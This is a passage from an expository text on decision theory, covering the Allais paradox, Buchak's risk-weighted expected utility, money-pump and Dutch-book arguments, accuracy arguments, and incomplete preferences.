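| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

You first choose between A and B, and then between C and D. A gives you 100 million for certain, while B gives a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. C gives an 11 per cent chance of 100 million, and D a 10 per cent chance of 500 million. Many people choose A and D, and Allais thought a reasonable person could do so.

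No utility function fits both choices. If A has a higher expected utility than B, then

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides gives

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0)

If D has a higher expected utility than C, then

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives

0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100)

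This contradicts the earlier result, however much or little the person values each prize.

To see the conflict with independence, let L be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of 500 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. A and B each give an 89 per cent chance of 100 million. The other 11 per cent leads to 100 million in A and to L in B. C is the same as A, and D the same as B, except that the 89 per cent chance is of nothing. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D.

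Allais gave two reasons for choosing A and D. A prudent person may value the certainty of a large prize in the first choice, whereas in the second choice neither option guarantees a prize and the chances of winning are almost equal. He also argued that an increase in the chance of winning nothing from zero to 1 per cent, as between A and B, matters more than an increase from 89 to 90 per cent, as between C and D.

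Strictly speaking, the table tests Savage's sure-thing principle, which is mathematically distinct from independence, but the usual choices violate both. The principle is most appealing if you imagine learning more about the draw. If you learned that the ball was numbered 12 or above, A would pay the same as B, and C the same as D. If you learned that it was numbered 11 or below, both problems would become a choice between 100 million and L. Baccelli and Hartmann note in *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2023) that Savage introduced the principle only as an informal dominance condition to motivate his formal axiom.

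### Regret and disappointment

One way to rescue expected utility is to describe the gambles' outcomes more fully, as Maurice did with staying at home. If ball 11 comes up after you choose B, you will bitterly regret giving up a certain 100 million, whereas after choosing D you can console yourself that you would probably have won nothing anyway. So perhaps the outcome is "nothing, with regret" under B and plain "nothing" under D.

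The contradiction then disappears. Suppose that plain nothing has a utility of 0, 100 million has a utility of 1, 500 million has a utility of 1.2, and nothing with regret has a utility of −2. The expected utilities are

A: 1
B: 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × (−2) = 0.99
C: 0.11 × 1 = 0.11
D: 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12

and A and D are the best choices. But the sure-thing principle now permits these choices only because it no longer applies to them. B and D used to have the same outcome on ball 11, and now they don't. The statistician Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that, on this approach, zero is no longer the same as zero.

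Baccelli and Mongin also object that the redescription is incomplete. Someone who chooses A will regret it if one of balls 1 to 10 comes up, since B would have paid 500 million. If we count every regret, comparing the two gambles ball by ball, the regrets in the first choice are exactly the same as those in the second. Balls 12 to 100 give no cause for regret in either choice. Someone who tries to minimise their greatest possible regret will therefore choose A and C, or B and D, but not A and D. Baccelli and Mongin find that more sophisticated theories that compare outcomes ball by ball don't produce Allais's choices either.

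Disappointment does better, because it compares what you won with what the *same* gamble might have given you. B pays 139 million on average and D pays 50 million, so winning nothing is more disappointing after choosing B. A cautious person who dislikes disappointment can therefore choose A and D. But the sure-thing principle rules out these comparisons between different balls when the outcomes are sums of money. If we instead include the disappointment in each outcome, A and B no longer have the same outcome on balls 12 to 100, because winning 100 million is slightly disappointing from B but not from A. The principle again doesn't apply to the case, so choosing A and D doesn't violate it.

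Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson let the value of winning nothing depend on what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they do this by extending Jeffrey's theory to include counterfactual propositions. Jeffrey's theory does not include the sure-thing principle, so this approach explains Allais's choices without defending the principle.

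### Buchak's theory of risk

Lara Buchak thinks that Allais's choices can be rational even if winning nothing is equally bad in every gamble. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, she posits a third attitude alongside credences and utilities: how much weight the agent gives to a gamble's worse possible results compared with its better ones.

A function r represents this attitude. It takes a probability and returns a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose that a gamble has outcomes x₁ to xₙ, ordered from worst to best, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

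REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + ... + pₙ) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + ... + r(pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since the agent is sure to do at least that well. It then adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, because an even chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 1/4.

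Sam, who preferred staying at home (worth 100) to a boat with an even chance of a year worth 20 or 200, could be cautious in this way. The boat's risk-weighted value is

20 + (1/2)² × (200 − 20) = 65

so Sam should stay at home. The traveller who ranks every ticket by the worst city it could lead to is a limiting case, for whom r(p) is 0 unless p is 1.

Buchak's example of a cautious agent is Rhoda, for whom r(p) = p². Suppose that nothing, 100 million and 500 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for her. Then

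A: 1
B: (0.99)² × 1 + (0.10)² × 1 = 0.9901
C: (0.11)² × 1 = 0.0121
D: (0.10)² × 2 = 0.02

Rhoda prefers A to B and D to C, which Allais thought reasonable. B's 1 per cent risk of nothing lowers its value by almost 2 per cent of the utility of 100 million, because r falls from 1 to 0.9801. D's chance of winning is 1 percentage point lower than C's, but this matters much less, because r falls only from 0.0121 to 0.01.

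Buchak's theory has its own representation theorem, which replaces the sure-thing principle with a weaker axiom. In 2024, Bottomley and Williamson proposed another alternative to expected utility, which allows people's attitudes to risk to vary with how much is at stake. Unlike Buchak's, their theory requires someone who is indifferent between two options to be indifferent between either one and a random choice between them.

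### Objections to Buchak

Briggs (2020), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argues that people like Rhoda can end up with a dominated strategy, meaning that another available course of choices would lead to something better in every possible state of the world. Suppose that before Rhoda chooses between A and B, someone offers to tell her whether the ball is numbered 11 or below, and to add a small bonus to whatever she wins. If she learns that it is, she will have to choose between 100 million and L, and she will choose L, which has a value of

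(10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65

against 1 for the 100 million. If she learns that the ball is numbered 12 or above, she will win 100 million anyway. So by accepting the offer she would in effect be choosing B with a bonus. She prefers A without the bonus, so she refuses. Yet she could have accepted and then taken the 100 million in either case, which would have given her A *with* the bonus.

Rhoda therefore turns down both free information and a bonus. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected utility maximiser will always seek free evidence that may bear on a decision.

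Buchak offers Rhoda two defences. She could be a resolute chooser, who makes a plan and sticks to it, in which case she would accept the offer and take the 100 million whatever she learned. Alternatively, she could treat her later choice as something she can only predict, like another person's choice. In that case A with the bonus is not really available to her, because she can't choose it at any one time. Two people can each act rationally and still produce a result that is worse for both than another they could have reached, and Buchak argues that the same is true of Rhoda before and after she gets the news. Buchak accepts that anyone who thinks both that people should treat their later choices this way and that ending up with a dominated strategy is irrational has to reject the theory.

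Briggs also points out that Rhoda can't give the parts of a gamble stable values. An expected utility maximiser could decide whether 100 million is better than L and use that answer in both of Allais's problems. Rhoda's answer depends on what she would get if one of the other balls were drawn. This makes ordinary decisions harder, though Buchak thinks Rhoda can still simplify them in natural ways.

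Richard Pettigrew argues that we can redescribe Rhoda as an expected utility maximiser. We count an outcome as a different outcome in each gamble, and adjust its utility to include the weight Rhoda gives it there. For example, suppose a gamble gives a 30 per cent chance of an outcome worth 3, a 30 per cent chance of one worth 5 and a 40 per cent chance of one worth 6. With the adjusted utilities 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, the gamble's expected utility is 4.14, which is also its risk-weighted value. Buchak replies that the best outcome now has the lowest utility. And if we subtract 3 from all the original utilities, which should make no difference, the adjusted ones become 0, 2.2 and 1.2, so the best outcome has a higher utility than the worst. The adjusted numbers do not seem to measure anything that Rhoda wants.

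Pettigrew also argues that Rhoda's valuations are inaccurate. Consider two bets on a fair coin, one of which pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails, while the other pays 100 on tails and nothing on heads. Rhoda values each at 25, and an expected utility maximiser values each at 50. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet turns out to be worth 100 and the other 0. If we measure inaccuracy by adding the squares of the errors, Rhoda's total is

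75² + 25² = 6250

and the expected utility maximiser's is

50² + 50² = 5000

Rhoda is further from the truth in both cases. Buchak answers that Rhoda has no reason to treat all errors alike, since it matters more to her to be right about bad results than about good ones. Rhoda wants to rank her options, and does not need to predict what each will turn out to be worth. Buchak admits that, on this view, we can no longer think of a rational person as simply trying to estimate the value of each option accurately.

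Thoma and Weisberg (2017) argue in *Risk writ large* that Buchak's theory should apply to full descriptions of outcomes. Even a certain 100 million can lead to many different lives, some of them unhappy, so strictly speaking A is a gamble too. On one natural way of describing Allais's gambles in full, the version of the theory that Buchak uses favours risk instead of avoiding it. If Thoma and Weisberg are right, the calculation for Rhoda may depend on leaving out much of what she cares about.

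### Is violating independence incoherent?

Even if Buchak's theory has these costs, it doesn't follow that Rhoda is incoherent in the way that someone with contradictory beliefs is. Cozic (2025), in *In what sense is normative decision theory a theory of rationality?*, asks whether independence and the sure-thing principle are requirements of coherence among attitudes, focusing on Worsnip's account of coherence. On that account, a set of attitudes is incoherent if it is part of what those attitudes are that anyone who has them all, and is fully aware of it, will tend to give up at least one.

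Linda might keep both of her contradictory beliefs about her job as long as she never thinks about them together. Once she does, it is hard to make sense of her still believing both. Similarly, if someone says "I am going to Venice, I know I can't go unless I buy a ticket, and I don't intend to buy one", we would doubt that they really intend to go.

Cyclic preferences probably also fail the test, if preferences are judgements about which option is more desirable. Someone who cares only about the cities would find it hard to keep making all three of the traveller's judgements. But Maurice can be fully aware of his preferences without any pressure to revise them, because he cares about not being a coward.

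Allais's choices seem much easier to sustain. Allais presented them as the choices of an ideal agent, and Buchak defends them knowing exactly which axiom they violate. This isn't conclusive, because a few philosophers sincerely claim to believe some contradictions, and someone can have a tendency to give something up without always doing so. But Rhoda can explain her preferences in a way that Linda can't explain her beliefs. Rhoda would rather have 100 million for certain than run even a small risk of getting nothing, but when she will probably get nothing anyway, she would rather try for the larger prize.

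Her attitude to information is harder for her to explain. She knows that if she learned that the ball was numbered 11 or below, she would prefer L to 100 million, and that if she learned that it wasn't, the choice would make no difference. Her current preference for A over B looks more like a conflict, since neither piece of news would leave her preferring A. But she can reply that the news changes the gamble she faces. Before the news, B offers only a 10 per cent chance of a larger prize than A guarantees. If she learns that the ball is numbered 11 or below, that chance rises to 10 in 11. An expected utility maximiser will think she should ignore this difference, but she can be fully aware of it and still care about it.

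Unlike Rhoda, some people who make Allais's choices believe that an outcome shared by two gambles should never affect the choice between them. Once they see the table, they will realise that their preferences conflict with their own view of what they ought to prefer. They are then like the employee who believes she ought to report a fault but does not intend to. They could become coherent by changing one of their choices, or by giving up the principle as Rhoda has.

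## What money pumps, Dutch books and accuracy arguments show

Rhoda can see exactly which axiom her preferences violate and still feel no pressure to change them. Defenders of decision theory therefore often describe a situation in which someone who violates a requirement suffers an avoidable loss, and conclude that rationality imposes the requirement. Money pumps apply this reasoning to preferences, and Dutch books to credences. Accuracy arguments also concern credences, but the loss is needless error instead of money.

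### Pumping the traveller

The traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. Suppose she holds a ticket to Cardiff and would pay $20 to exchange any ticket for one she prefers. A dealer makes her three offers, and she accepts each of them:

| Offer | She gives up | She gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cardiff | Amsterdam | $20 |
| 2 | Amsterdam | Bangkok | $40 |
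| 3 | Bangkok | Cardiff | $60 |

She now has her original ticket and $60 less, and the dealer can start again.

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example of this kind in 1955, and *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) retells it. Mr S. prefers being a full professor on $5,000 to being an associate professor on $5,500, and prefers that to being an assistant professor on $6,000. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because it pays so much more. His head of department charges him $25 for each change of post.

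The price could be much lower than $20. The argument assumes only that if the traveller prefers one ticket to another, she would give up some amount, perhaps tiny, of money or anything else she cares about to get it.

### Seeing the trades coming

Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that the traveller could foresee the result of the trades. If she knows about all three offers, she can compare keeping Cardiff for nothing with getting it back for $60, and refuse the first offer. Hiding the later offers from her would not answer the objection. Gustafsson (2022) accepts in *Money-Pump Arguments* that losing money to a dealer who has information you lack may not be irrational, so a convincing pump has to work on someone who knows the whole set-up in advance.

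A traveller who thinks ahead will accept the first offer and refuse the second. She can work this out by backward induction, which means predicting her last choice first and using that prediction to make the earlier ones. At the third offer, she would rather have Cardiff for a total of $60 than Bangkok for $40. If she accepted the second offer, she would therefore end up with Cardiff for $60, whereas if she refused it, she would keep Amsterdam for $20. She prefers Amsterdam, so she would refuse. The first offer is therefore a choice between Amsterdam for $20 and Cardiff for nothing, and she buys Amsterdam. Nobody has exploited her, because she has paid for a ticket she prefers to her old one.

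Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money pump with foresight*, rebuilt the argument with a more persistent dealer. There are three rounds, and if the traveller refuses an offer, the dealer repeats it in the next round. In a simplified version, the only exchange that costs anything is the one from Bangkok to Cardiff, at $20. In the last round she will accept whatever the dealer offers, since each exchange gives her a city she prefers. She can then work out where the first offer leads:

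- If she refuses it, she still has Cardiff in the second round. Accepting Amsterdam then would lead to Bangkok in the last round, while refusing again would lead to Amsterdam. She would accept, and end up with Bangkok.
- If she accepts it, she has Amsterdam in the second round. Accepting Bangkok then would lead to Cardiff less $20, while refusing would lead to Bangkok. She would accept, and end up with Cardiff less $20.

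Since she prefers Cardiff less $20 to Bangkok, she accepts the first offer and eventually pays $20 for the ticket she started with.

The weak point is her prediction of what she would do after refusing the first offer. According to the argument, refusing is irrational. If she found that she had refused, she would have some reason to doubt that she would choose rationally in later rounds, and she can't predict that she would end up with Bangkok without assuming that she would choose rationally.

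Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem by asking for the money first. The traveller again holds a ticket to Cardiff, and the dealer makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. Pay $20 and keep Cardiff.
2. Exchange Cardiff for Bangkok.
3. Exchange Cardiff for Amsterdam.

She would take Amsterdam at the third offer, so the second offer is in effect a choice between Bangkok and Amsterdam. She would take Bangkok, so the first offer is in effect a choice between Cardiff less $20 and Bangkok. She pays the $20, although she could have kept her Cardiff ticket for nothing by refusing all three offers.

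This version does not require her to trust herself after an irrational choice. Suppose that it is rational to refuse the first offer. Then she is still rational, and still trusts herself, when she hears the second. If it were rational to refuse that one too, she would expect to take Amsterdam at the third. But she prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, so refusing the second offer would not be rational, and she would take Bangkok. Foreseeing this, she should have paid the $20 at the first offer, because she prefers Cardiff less $20 to Bangkok. This contradicts the supposition that she could rationally refuse it.

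With a longer series of offers, the dealer can charge far more. If she would always pay one cent extra for an option she prefers, however much she was already paying, enough offers would lead her to pay over a million dollars for her own ticket.

Arif Ahmed has proposed a rule that would let the traveller escape the pump. Where possible, she should avoid any option that might lead to a result she would not have picked if she could have chosen directly among all the possible results. She would never pick Cardiff less $20 directly, because Cardiff for nothing is better, so she refuses to pay. Gustafsson thinks the proof still shows this refusal to be irrational, but he also has a pump that Ahmed's rule does not stop. In this one, the traveller starts with a lottery ticket that gives her an equal chance of each city. For $10, the dealer will leave her alone. If she refuses, the dealer will wait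 for the draw and then offer to exchange the city she has won for the one she prefers to it, for $20. She knows she would accept and end up with an equal chance of each city less $20, so she pays the $10. Both results are worse than the free lottery ticket, so she would not have picked either directly, and Ahmed's rule therefore can't require her to avoid them both.

### Gustafsson's assumptions

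Gustafsson lists what the argument against cyclic preferences needs. Three of the assumptions are requirements of rationality:

- People who have not yet chosen irrationally use backward induction.
- Nobody knowingly pays for something they could have kept for nothing.
- If you prefer one thing to another, there is some price you would pay to have the first instead of the second.

He also relies on three further principles:

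- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, not on offers that have already passed.
- The situation that the pump describes is possible.
- If some combination of preferences would force you to violate a requirement of rationality in any possible situation, it is irrational to have that combination in every situation.

The argument also assumes that the traveller's preferences stay the same throughout. Gustafsson constructs similar money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but his argument for continuity is only "almost" a money pump.

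Someone who rejects the principle about past offers can defend resolute choice, as Edward McClennen does. A resolute traveller decides at the start to refuse every offer and keeps to this plan even when the dealer offers her Amsterdam. Gustafsson asks how she manages it. If she still prefers Amsterdam, all things considered, she is choosing against her own preference. If making the plan has changed her preference, she has escaped only by giving up her cyclic preferences, which is what the argument was meant to show she should do. And if the plan makes her unable to accept, she must have had an extra option at the start, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast, which the original set-up did not include.

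The first of these replies is the most open to doubt. Bratman's planning theory suggests that people need some stability in their plans, and the traveller learns nothing during the offers that she didn't know when she made her plan. Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that because rationality applies to each action separately, it does not require resoluteness. The money pump needs the stronger claim that rationality forbids resoluteness, because if the traveller is permitted to be resolute, her preferences do not force her into a loss.

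Buchak also defended Rhoda by comparing her present and future selves to two people who each act rationally but together do worse than they could have. Gustafsson replies that two people can get into this position because they want different things. The traveller has the same preferences from the first offer to the last, and her later selves know what her earlier selves have chosen, so she should have no trouble coordinating with herself.

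The traveller might also say that she dislikes paying for a ticket she could have kept for nothing, and would rather have Bangkok. In that case "Cardiff less $20" leaves out something she cares about, and the pump doesn't work as described. Gustafsson answers that rationality requires her to be indifferent to how she came by her ticket. But a moderate Humean cannot accept that rationality requires anyone to be indifferent between two particular outcomes, whatever else they prefer. A Humean could instead restrict the argument to people who don't care how they came by their tickets. It would still apply to the traveller, who was assumed to care only about the cities and her money.

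Maurice's preferences raise a doubt about whether the situation is possible, because he can never choose between mountaineering and staying at home after turning down Rome. Gustafsson thinks Maurice may reasonably care about being a coward, but not about which trip he turned down. A choice between mountaineering and staying at home *without being a coward* is possible. If Maurice would still go mountaineering, a dealer could money-pump him, and if he would stay at home, his preferences do not form a cycle.

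### A Dutch book

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it will not. A bet that pays $1 if it rains seems to be worth $0.60 to them, and so does a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells them both bets for a total of $1.20. Exactly one of the bets will pay out:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain, bought for $0.60 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
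| Bet on no rain, bought for $0.60 | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Total | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

On $1 bets, the bettor always loses the amount by which the sum of the two credences exceeds 1. In the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the credences in a proposition and its negation are both 0.51, so the bettor pays $1.02 for a certain $1. If the credences add up to less than 1, the bookmaker buys the bets instead of selling them.

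The same method works for other violations of the rules of probability. In *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019), Joachim is 60 per cent confident that Sarah is an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30 per cent confident that she is an astrophysicist. He would pay $0.60 for a $1 bet on the first claim and sell a $1 bet on the second for $0.30, which would leave him $0.30 down before the bets are settled. If Sarah is both, the two $1 payouts cancel out. If she is an astrophysicist but not an activist, he pays out another $1. If she is not an astrophysicist, neither bet pays out. He therefore loses at least $0.30 in every case.

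*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) breaks all Dutch book arguments into three premises. The first describes which choices a set of credences leads to, or should lead to. The second is a theorem that credences that violate the rule in question lead to choices with some bad feature, such as a sure loss, while credences that obey it do not. The third is that making choices with this feature is irrational when one could have avoided them. The second half of the theorem matters because if everyone were open to a sure loss, this would not count against any particular credences.

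Mathematicians can prove the theorem, so most of the dispute is about the other two premises. The bookmaker assumes that a person with a credence of 0.6 in rain will pay $0.60 for a $1 bet on it, and that buying one bet does not change what they will pay for the next. The first assumption could be false, as it is for Nadia's cousin, who has credences of 0.49 and 0.09 but would pay their square roots, $0.70 and $0.30, for the two bets. The cousin would then pay $1 in total, which is exactly what the bets will return together.

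Even the credences of 0.6 and 0.6 do not guarantee a loss if the person uses a different rule for accepting bets. Daoust (2022), in *Structural Rationality and the Property of Coherence*, cites Brian Hedden's observation that some people with incoherent credences will never accept a losing set of bets, provided that they accept only bets whose expected value is not negative. Suppose the person multiplies what they might gain by their credence in winning, and what they might lose by their credence in losing. The expected value of the bet on rain at a price of $0.60 is then

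0.6 × 0.40 − 0.6 × 0.60 = −0.12

so they will refuse it. They will pay at most $0.50 for either bet, and two bets at $0.50 cost no more than they return. More generally, since the two credences are equal, they accept a bet only if what they stand to gain is at least as much as what they stand to lose. Bets like this can never add up to a loss in both cases. For people whose credences add up to 1, the two rules always agree, so the difference matters only for the people the argument is meant to criticise.

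### The same credences and the truth

An accuracy argument does without bets. It treats credences as estimates of the truth, where a true proposition has the value 1 and a false one has the value 0. We can measure the inaccuracy of a person's credences by adding up the squares of their errors. If it rains, credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain have an inaccuracy of

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52

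If it doesn't rain, the two errors change places and the total is still 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have an inaccuracy of

(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50

in both cases. So anyone with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 could have been closer to the truth whatever the weather. Decision theorists call the first pair of credences "accuracy dominated" by the second.

When two such credences do not add up to 1, there is always a dominating pair. We can find one by adding the same amount to each credence, or subtracting it, until the sum is 1. For Nadia's cousin, adding 0.21 to each turns 0.49 and 0.09 into 0.70 and 0.30, which are Nadia's own credences. Her inaccuracy is 0.18 if it rains and 0.98 if it doesn't, while the cousin's is about 0.27 and 1.07. We can therefore use the accuracy argument to criticise the cousin, even though a bookmaker can't exploit the cousin's betting. No other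 pair is more accurate than Nadia's in both cases.

James Joyce introduced accuracy arguments in 1998, and Pettigrew has developed them. As Daoust explains, they usually assume that only true beliefs have epistemic value in themselves and only false beliefs have epistemic disvalue. They also need the principle that it is irrational to have one set of credences when another set would be more accurate whatever happens.

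The result also depends on how we measure inaccuracy. If we add up the errors without squaring them, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 score 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and so do credences of 0.5 and 0.5. By this measure, no pair of credences can do better than another both if it rains and if it doesn't, because each pair's scores for the two cases add up to 2. One argument for squaring is that the simpler measure rewards exaggeration. If Nadia is 70 per cent confident of rain, she would expect a smaller error from being certain of it (0.3 on average) than from staying at 0.7 (0.42). With squared errors, she expects to do best by staying at 0.7. This is a good reason to prefer squared errors, but it relies on expected values, so it may not persuade someone who doubts that credences should obey the rules of probability.

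### Whether loss explains incoherence

If clashing attitudes always led to avoidable loss, incoherence might simply be having attitudes that lead to such loss. Easwaran and Fitelson hold a view close to this, since they think coherence requirements are united by ruling out dominated attitudes. Such a view would also explain what is wrong with incoherence, because a person who could have done better whatever happened seems to be managing their mental life badly.

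But most people will never meet a dealer like the traveller's. Suppose she lives on an island where the only travel agent is honest and nobody else knows her preferences. She will never lose money because of them, so nothing is wrong with her if only actual losses matter. She would lose money if she met such a dealer, but it is unclear why a merely possible loss should make her irrational now. A bird-watcher, for example, is not irrational just because an eccentric billionaire might have fined people for watching birds.

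In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Pettigrew (2020) argues that because credences have the role of guiding decisions, credences that would guide them badly are defective even if the decisions never come up. Pettigrew also raises the objection that someone may think they are very unlikely ever to face such a set-up. Gustafsson replies that there is no "rational luck", so whether a person is rational cannot depend on the situation they happen to be in. He adds that his argument is meant to expose a problem in the structure of cyclic preferences, not to show that they are harmful or that avoiding them is useful. If so, the traveller is as irrational on her island as anywhere else, but the loss is not what makes her irrational.

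David Lewis took this view of Dutch books. In a passage that Levy quotes, he remarks that there are not many sneaky Dutchmen about, and that you could refuse to do business with one anyway. For Lewis, the real trouble is that you hold "two contradictory opinions" about how much a single transaction is worth. The person who is 60 per cent confident of rain and 60 per cent confident of no rain values the two bets separately at 60 cents each, or $1.20 in total. But together the bets are certain to pay $1, and anyone who notices this will value the pair at $1. The person has this conflict whether or not a bookmaker exploits it.

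Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, agrees that the loss is only a symptom, but he locates the fault in people's beliefs, as the accuracy argument does, rather than in how they value bets. He imagines an agent who has beliefs about the world but no preferences. Such an agent would not value any transaction, so it could not value the same one in two different ways. Yet something would surely be wrong with the agent if it thought sausages for dinner more likely than sausages or fish. Christensen suggests that credences *justify* evaluating certain bets as fair, other things being equal, even if the person never evaluates any bets. If we can tell without looking at the world that a set of bets guarantees a loss, something is wrong with treating them all as fair, and so with the credences that would justify doing so. He does not regard this as a proof, since it relies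 on an intuitive connection between credences and bets.

A sure loss is not always a sign of incoherence, however. Suppose a patient is now 50 per cent confident that it will rain on Friday. She knows that the medicine she must take tonight will make her 90 per cent confident of it, whatever the evidence. Today a bookmaker pays her $0.50 for a promise to pay out $1 if it rains. Tomorrow the bookmaker sells her a $1 bet on rain for $0.90. The two bets cancel out, leaving her $0.40 poorer, though each price was fair by her credences at the time. She violates a principle called Reflection, which roughly requires people to trust the credences they expect to have later. But Christensen points out that distrusting one's future beliefs can be sensible, for example when one expects drugs to cause them.

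She could avoid the loss if she foresaw the second bet, and Rabinowicz notes that a bookmaker needs to be persistent here too. He uses the comparison to question whether exploitability must be proof of irrationality, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz deliberately leave the question open in their joint article. One could answer that the patient's credences clash only across time, whereas the traveller has all three preferences at once. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, instead counts people as incoherent only if they would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under any interpretation of the claims involved. Bets on rain and on no rain at $0.60 each will together lose money whatever "rain" means. The patient's loss depends on a particular fact about what she will believe tomorrow, so Mahtani concludes that the Dutch book argument for Reflection fails.

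Akrasia is the opposite case, since it seems to involve incoherence without loss. The employee believes that she ought to report a fault but does not intend to, and it is hard to see what trades a dealer could offer that would exploit this. According to Daoust, no known argument shows that people who violate enkrasia or means-end coherence are open to exploitation.

Daoust also tests a version of akrasia that involves only beliefs. Suppose the employee believes that she has sufficient evidence that the fault is dangerous, but does not believe that it is dangerous. A true belief scores 1, a false belief −1, and the absence of a belief 0. She therefore scores 1 if her evidence is sufficient and −1 if it is not. If she also believed that the fault was dangerous, she would do worse whenever the evidence was sufficient but misleading, because her true belief and her false one would total 0. If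 she gave up her belief about the evidence, she would score 0 instead of 1 when the evidence was sufficient. Daoust goes through the other consistent combinations and finds none that does better in every case, so her akratic beliefs are not dominated.

This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that avoidable loss is what makes attitudes incoherent, since akrasia is a standard example of incoherence. They would have to deny that akrasia is incoherent or find a loss that nobody has yet identified. People who treat loss as a symptom of incoherence can accept that some kinds of incoherence don't produce it. But Lewis's diagnosis does not explain akrasia either. The employee may have a single opinion about reporting the fault, and her failure is that she does not intend to act on it. So even if Lewis is right about Dutch books, evaluating the same thing in two ways is only one kind of incoherence.

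### Choosing without a dealer

If the loss is only a symptom, it should be possible to show what is wrong with cyclic preferences without appealing to the loss. Gustafsson tried this in 2013 by giving Mr S. a single choice among all three posts. Whichever he takes, he prefers another, so no choice satisfies him.

Levy objects that preferences between pairs of options may not determine what someone prefers when all three are available. Maurice, for example, could happily choose Rome from the full list, since he would not feel like a coward for going there. Mr S. could choose at random. Levy concludes that neither version of the money pump shows that cyclic preferences are irrational. This is convincing if a preference is just a tendency to pick one thing over another in a two-way choice, but less convincing if it is a judgement about which option is more desirable. A traveller who cares only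 about the cities, and judges Amsterdam more desirable than Cardiff, has no reason to change her mind when Bangkok becomes an option. She could pick a ticket at random, but her three judgements would still conflict.

Broome makes the related point that the dealer makes money from how the traveller is disposed to choose (her broad preferences), and her desires matter only if they affect her choices. Suppose that her desires form a cycle but she always takes whichever city comes first in the alphabet. She will exchange Cardiff for Amsterdam and then refuse every further offer, so the dealer can't pump her. But the dealer could ruin someone with orderly desires whose dispositions to choose form a cycle. To use the money pump to criticise the first traveller's desires, we would have to add that people should be disposed to choose what they desire more. That is another requirement of coherence,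 and she can violate it without losing money.

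## Incomplete preferences and the claim that avoiding loss forces utility maximisation

A dealer can pump the traveller because she prefers each ticket she receives to the one she gives up. People who have no preference about an exchange are harder to pump. The completeness axiom rules such people out unless they are indifferent between the options. Nobody who violates the axiom can maximise expected utility, because utilities are numbers, and one of any two numbers is larger unless they are equal. Yet Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) point out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that incomplete preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life. Under orthodox decision theory, people who have them are irrational and get no advice.

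### Indifference and preferential gaps

In an example from Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), someone chooses between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose she prefers neither. She might be indifferent, as most people are between two pots that each hold ten dollars. But if someone adds a dollar to one pot, people will prefer that pot. If she still has no preference when someone adds a dollar to the egg, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

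Taking a dollar away is the same test in reverse. Let A be the egg, A− the egg less a dollar, and B the album, and let ∥ stand for a gap. The collector's preferences are

A ≻ A−, A ∥ B, A− ∥ B

We can't describe these gaps as indifference, because that would give A, B and A− the same utility, even though she prefers A to A−.

Having to choose doesn't make her indifferent between the options. She may pick at random, as may someone choosing between identical pots, but an extra dollar with one pot would decide that person's choice and might not decide hers. A large enough sum might decide hers too.

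Gustafsson accepts this test. He sees no practical difference between indifference and a gap that any improvement, however small, would close. He also assumes that if the collector's gap survives a small loss from the egg, it will survive some small loss from the album too. This assumption may fail for someone who cannot compare existing with never existing, since nothing could make never existing slightly worse. Gustafsson sets this case aside because no decision a person faces could result in that person never having existed.

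Gustafsson argues that completeness requires only that an agent be disposed to rank any two options on comparing them, just as a calculator can work out any sum without storing them all. The agent doesn't need an existing opinion about every possible pair, which nobody could have. The collector still violates completeness, because she has compared the egg with the album and doesn't rank them. But she can be fully aware of this without feeling any pressure to change, so her lack of a ranking does not look incoherent on Worsnip's account of coherence. A defender of completeness therefore needs some further argument against it.

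### A pump that does not force anyone

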